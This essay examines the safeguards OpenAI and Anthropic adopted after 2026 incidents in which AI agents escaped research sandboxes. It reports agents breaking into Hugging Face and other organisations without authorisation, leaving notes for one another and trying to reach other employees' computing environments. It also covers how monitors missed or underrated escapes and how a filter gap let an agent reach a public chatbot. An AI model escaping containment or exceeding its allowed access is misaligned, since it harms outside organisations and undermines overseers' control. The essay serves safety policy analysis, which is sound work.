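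But ordinary mistakes did set off serious attacks that nobody had ordered, and the companies were slow to notice. Scharre measured danger by the harm a system can do before a person corrects it. OpenAI's investigation began eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had cut them off, and METR found that activity had already dropped on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended at once. METR could not establish why they ended, and as far as anyone knows it was luck.

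Anthropic took much longer to detect its incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the end of the next day had identified all three incidents from evidence that had been in its own records for up to three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

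## Safeguards adopted after the breaches, and the human errors each can catch

After the July disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to use software to search more thoroughly for such incidents, let outsiders do some of the checking, and paused some of their work while they made repairs. These measures catch different human errors. The breaches involved at least four: a mistake in setting up a test, an alarm staff misread, pressure to continue, and a danger nobody had imagined, such as agents leaving notes for one another.

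### Software that checks people's work

One inspection before a test begins is not enough, because a network that was closed then may open later. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that its systems change quickly, and that gaps often appear through human error or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. If staff are equally likely to introduce a fault at any time, it stays open for an average of 45 days before the next check when checks happen every 90 days, and for half an hour when they happen hourly. In July, agents found a new way out of OpenAI's rebuilt package service within two days, so a quarterly inspection would probably have come too late.

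OpenAI is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments repeatedly, to check whether they are still closed. It ran a large exercise of this kind during a pause in training in late September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents found unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Some of these weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI's engineers had been strengthening these environments since July, so the exercise is good evidence that automated attacks find configuration errors that people miss. But it doesn't show how many remain, and a more capable model might find others.

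Other software watches the models while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.
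3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other use with tools.

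The case for such software is strong. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a quiet display, a problem software doesn't have. Software can also keep up with the agents. Before and during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 working days to finish.

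But people still decide what to monitor. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses of its models it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs, so a manager who is short of computers has a reason to exempt some work.

Monitoring in stages costs less than having every monitor examine everything, but a case that the first stage misses never reaches the later ones. If each of two stages catches 95% of the dangerous activity that reaches it, together they catch only about 90%. Two independent monitors with the same catch rate would miss only 0.25% if both examined everything. But they are unlikely to be independent if engineers built them on the same model or tuned them on the same past incidents, because they would tend to miss the same things.

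A company can estimate how much its monitors miss with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one monitor finds 40 real incidents, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's incidents. If the two are independent, it probably finds about half of all incidents, so there were about 60. Together the lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 10 escaped both monitors. If the monitors have the same blind spots, their lists overlap more and the company underestimates how many incidents it missed.

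Monitors are weakest against dangers nobody has imagined, because someone has to specify, at least roughly, what they should detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions rather than single ones. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

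That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the replay gives little evidence of how they would handle new ones. Calling the missed cases "minor" is also a judgement. In one of them, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. The notes that agents left for one another in May would probably have looked minor as well.

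### Turning an alert into a decision

Requiring staff to pause unless they can rule out danger is probably the most useful change for catching misread alarms. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep the test running. *Challenger*'s engineers had the opposite burden of having to show that the launch was unsafe.

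The rule also makes economic sense. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause, staff should stop whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the decision is left to them, they might keep working, because they see the lost work immediately while strangers suffer most of the harm.

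False alarms will make the rule harder to follow. Suppose 1 in 100,000 runs is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous run but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. A million runs would then produce 10 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who have seen 100 false alarms for every real one will be more likely to assume the next is false, just as the Therac-25's operators stopped paying attention to its error messages. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangerous runs.

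OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end a test if the staff it pages do not respond quickly. It also plans to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, who can order a stop and who approves a restart. These procedures address the failure of 5 July, when the leaders handling the emergency did not know what other staff had found a week earlier. They do not prevent a senior person who knows all the facts from deciding to continue.

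### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Someone outside the company may be better able to resist pressure to continue. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI promised to do so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access much like an employee's.

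NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them.

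Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also creating a middle tier, whose members will see more than SecureBio does and will not need approval.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic chose METR, which can publish its findings but cannot stop a training run. Banks don't choose their inspectors, who work for regulators that can order a bank to change. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets, although a person familiar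 with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR used its freedom to publicly question Anthropic's judgement that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. A reviewer too worried about losing access would probably have been less outspoken.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, which should help METR find out about problems that never reach a written report. But evaluators who share an office and tools with a company's risk assessors may come to share their assumptions too, which would make the evaluators' check less independent. METR could limit this by rotating its staff, or by having a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic review their conclusions.

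Outside reviewers have found errors that a company's own staff had missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier that year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its public products, but by 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

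Evaluators make mistakes too, as Irregular did when it left a connection open. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests let a second evaluator catch the first one's mistakes.

An evaluator also needs to know that an incident has happened. METR attributed much of the scientific value of its investigation into the July attack to OpenAI's willingness to share data. American air-accident investigators do not depend on an airline's goodwill. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* accuses the company of keeping quiet about a related incident while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. In another case, an agent got into an Australian government health portal without permission on 18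 June. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government after another 30 days, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. An outside evaluator could shorten the first delay only by searching the records itself, but a legal duty to report could shorten the second.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January a more formal system than inviting a few evaluators. By an audit they mean that outside experts with secure access to confidential information verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions, and not just one model. They distinguish four levels of assurance:

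- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced models.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information and less reason to take the company's word. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **Level 3** would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
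- **Level 4** would let an auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

They acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company could therefore pass the best audit available today while concealing something important.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. That suits AI better than an annual certificate would. For example, if an auditor had approved a training run because the model had no internet access, the approval would end as soon as a monitor recorded a connection.

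They are particularly concerned about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose some factories for a different system. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory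 had met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed. Judging an AI model is also much harder than measuring pollution, but the experiment is good evidence that the same profession can produce much more honest audits under different rules.

Independent auditors can still do poor work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. In 2023 that body found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it examined. It picks many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is, but AI auditors have only a few years of practice, compared with more than a century for financial auditors.

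Lawmakers have begun to address auditing. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, so outside checks there need not depend on a company's goodwill. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would give companies a good reason to seek certification, but if they could choose among several certifiers, they would also have a reason to choose the least demanding. Under AB 1405, introduced the same year, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to it.

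The White House accord is much weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 and pledged, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or ignored a critical one would face embarrassment but no penalty. It may still be a useful first step, because a company that has publicly accepted the principle will find it harder to oppose a law requiring the same thing. OpenAI already says it wants such a law. Its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts.

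### Pauses, and what should end them

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. In August it disclosed that it had also paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it postponed training its next model.

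A pause limits the harm from errors nobody has found yet and gives people time to look for them, though it does not find any itself. This makes it one of the few measures that help against a danger nobody has imagined. However, OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research, which create pressure to restart. The attack on Hugging Face came only four days after OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests.

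Later in September OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four arguments that one might make for an advanced AI system:

- it is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- the controls around it would prevent one;
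- it could cause one, but its developers have good reason to trust it not to;
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe, an argument meant for systems much more powerful than today's.

The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The second depends on sandboxes, monitors and the people who look after them, so human error matters most there.

Writing down the argument that a system is safe, known as a safety case, helps because the writer has to list the assumptions, which a colleague can then test one by one. But it can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was only about a year old and had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying must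 be safe anyway. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have yet to absorb much of what older industries learned about making these arguments well.

### The lapse of 20 September

OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that went wrong on 20 September, two months after the company's first repairs. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the safety case's two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

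The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web for information about someone who had written a blog post. When that failed, it found a gap in the network filter and used it to question a public chatbot. The harm seems to have been negligible, but the first assumption was false. The model's training did not prevent this behaviour either, although OpenAI said the reward signal had correctly penalised it.

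The second assumption held, at least this time. The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent got through, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, by contrast, OpenAI did not begin investigating until eight days after agents broke into Hugging Face.

The run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert, so almost nine-tenths of the time between the agent's first outside contact and the stop came after a person knew about it. If staff had stopped the run within 30 minutes, as OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts requires, it would have ended about 48 minutes after that first contact instead of nearly three hours. The missing automatic stop may have reassured staff despite the alert, much as a silent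 computer aid reassured the students in Skitka's experiment.

OpenAI's first repairs had not closed the network, and its own agents found more ways out during the pause that followed. But detection had improved, and OpenAI caught this escape far sooner than the one in July, before the agent had done any known damage.

One quick alert does not show that detection had become reliable. When OpenAI looked further, it found that other agents had also reached outside services and that its monitor had sometimes underrated the seriousness of these cases. In some cases, an agent's requests had left the sandbox but failed to get the information it wanted, and people or software had wrongly treated that failure as a sign that the agent had not got out. Confidence in the network filter may have encouraged that mistake, in which case the safety case's two assumptions were less independent than they looked.

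The number of known incidents cannot settle the question either. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its agents may have been escaping more often, or the company may have been looking harder. Suppose a company has 10 escapes a month and detects 2 of them. If it cuts escapes to 5 and detects 4, the number it reports doubles even though the number of escapes has halved. Planting harmless test escapes and counting how many the monitors catch would give a better measure.

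OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape, and improved its system for shutting runs down. It resumed the paused work on 1 October, 11 days after the lapse. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said its tests had not found any easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, but this does not rule out a difficult way. OpenAI itself decided to restart, based on its own tests, so the pause offered little protection against pressure to continue.

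### Which errors each safeguard can catch

These ratings are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has yet measured how often each safeguard catches each kind of error.

| Safeguard | Slip in set-up | Misread alarm | Pressure to continue | Danger nobody imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous automated attacks on the sandbox | Good, if the tests cover the faulty part | None | Weak: managers can overrule a bad result | Fair: attacking agents may find new routes |
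| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Fair, but only after an agent uses the gap | Weak: people still interpret the alert | None | Weak, unless it resembles something known |
| Automatic stop, or a duty to pause | Limits the harm | Good, if the stop works | Fair: staff need a reason to continue, not to stop | Weak: something must first raise an alert |
| Embedded evaluators | Fair | Fair, usually afterwards | Fair: they can publish but not stop a run | Fair, if they don't share the staff's assumptions |
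| Audits required by law | Fair, but a new slip can follow the audit | Fair, afterwards | Good, if a regulator can act on the findings | Weak: auditors mostly check against existing standards |
| Pause until a safety case is ready | Good, if someone tests each assumption | Weak | Good only if someone else approves the restart | Fair: it limits exposure while people look |
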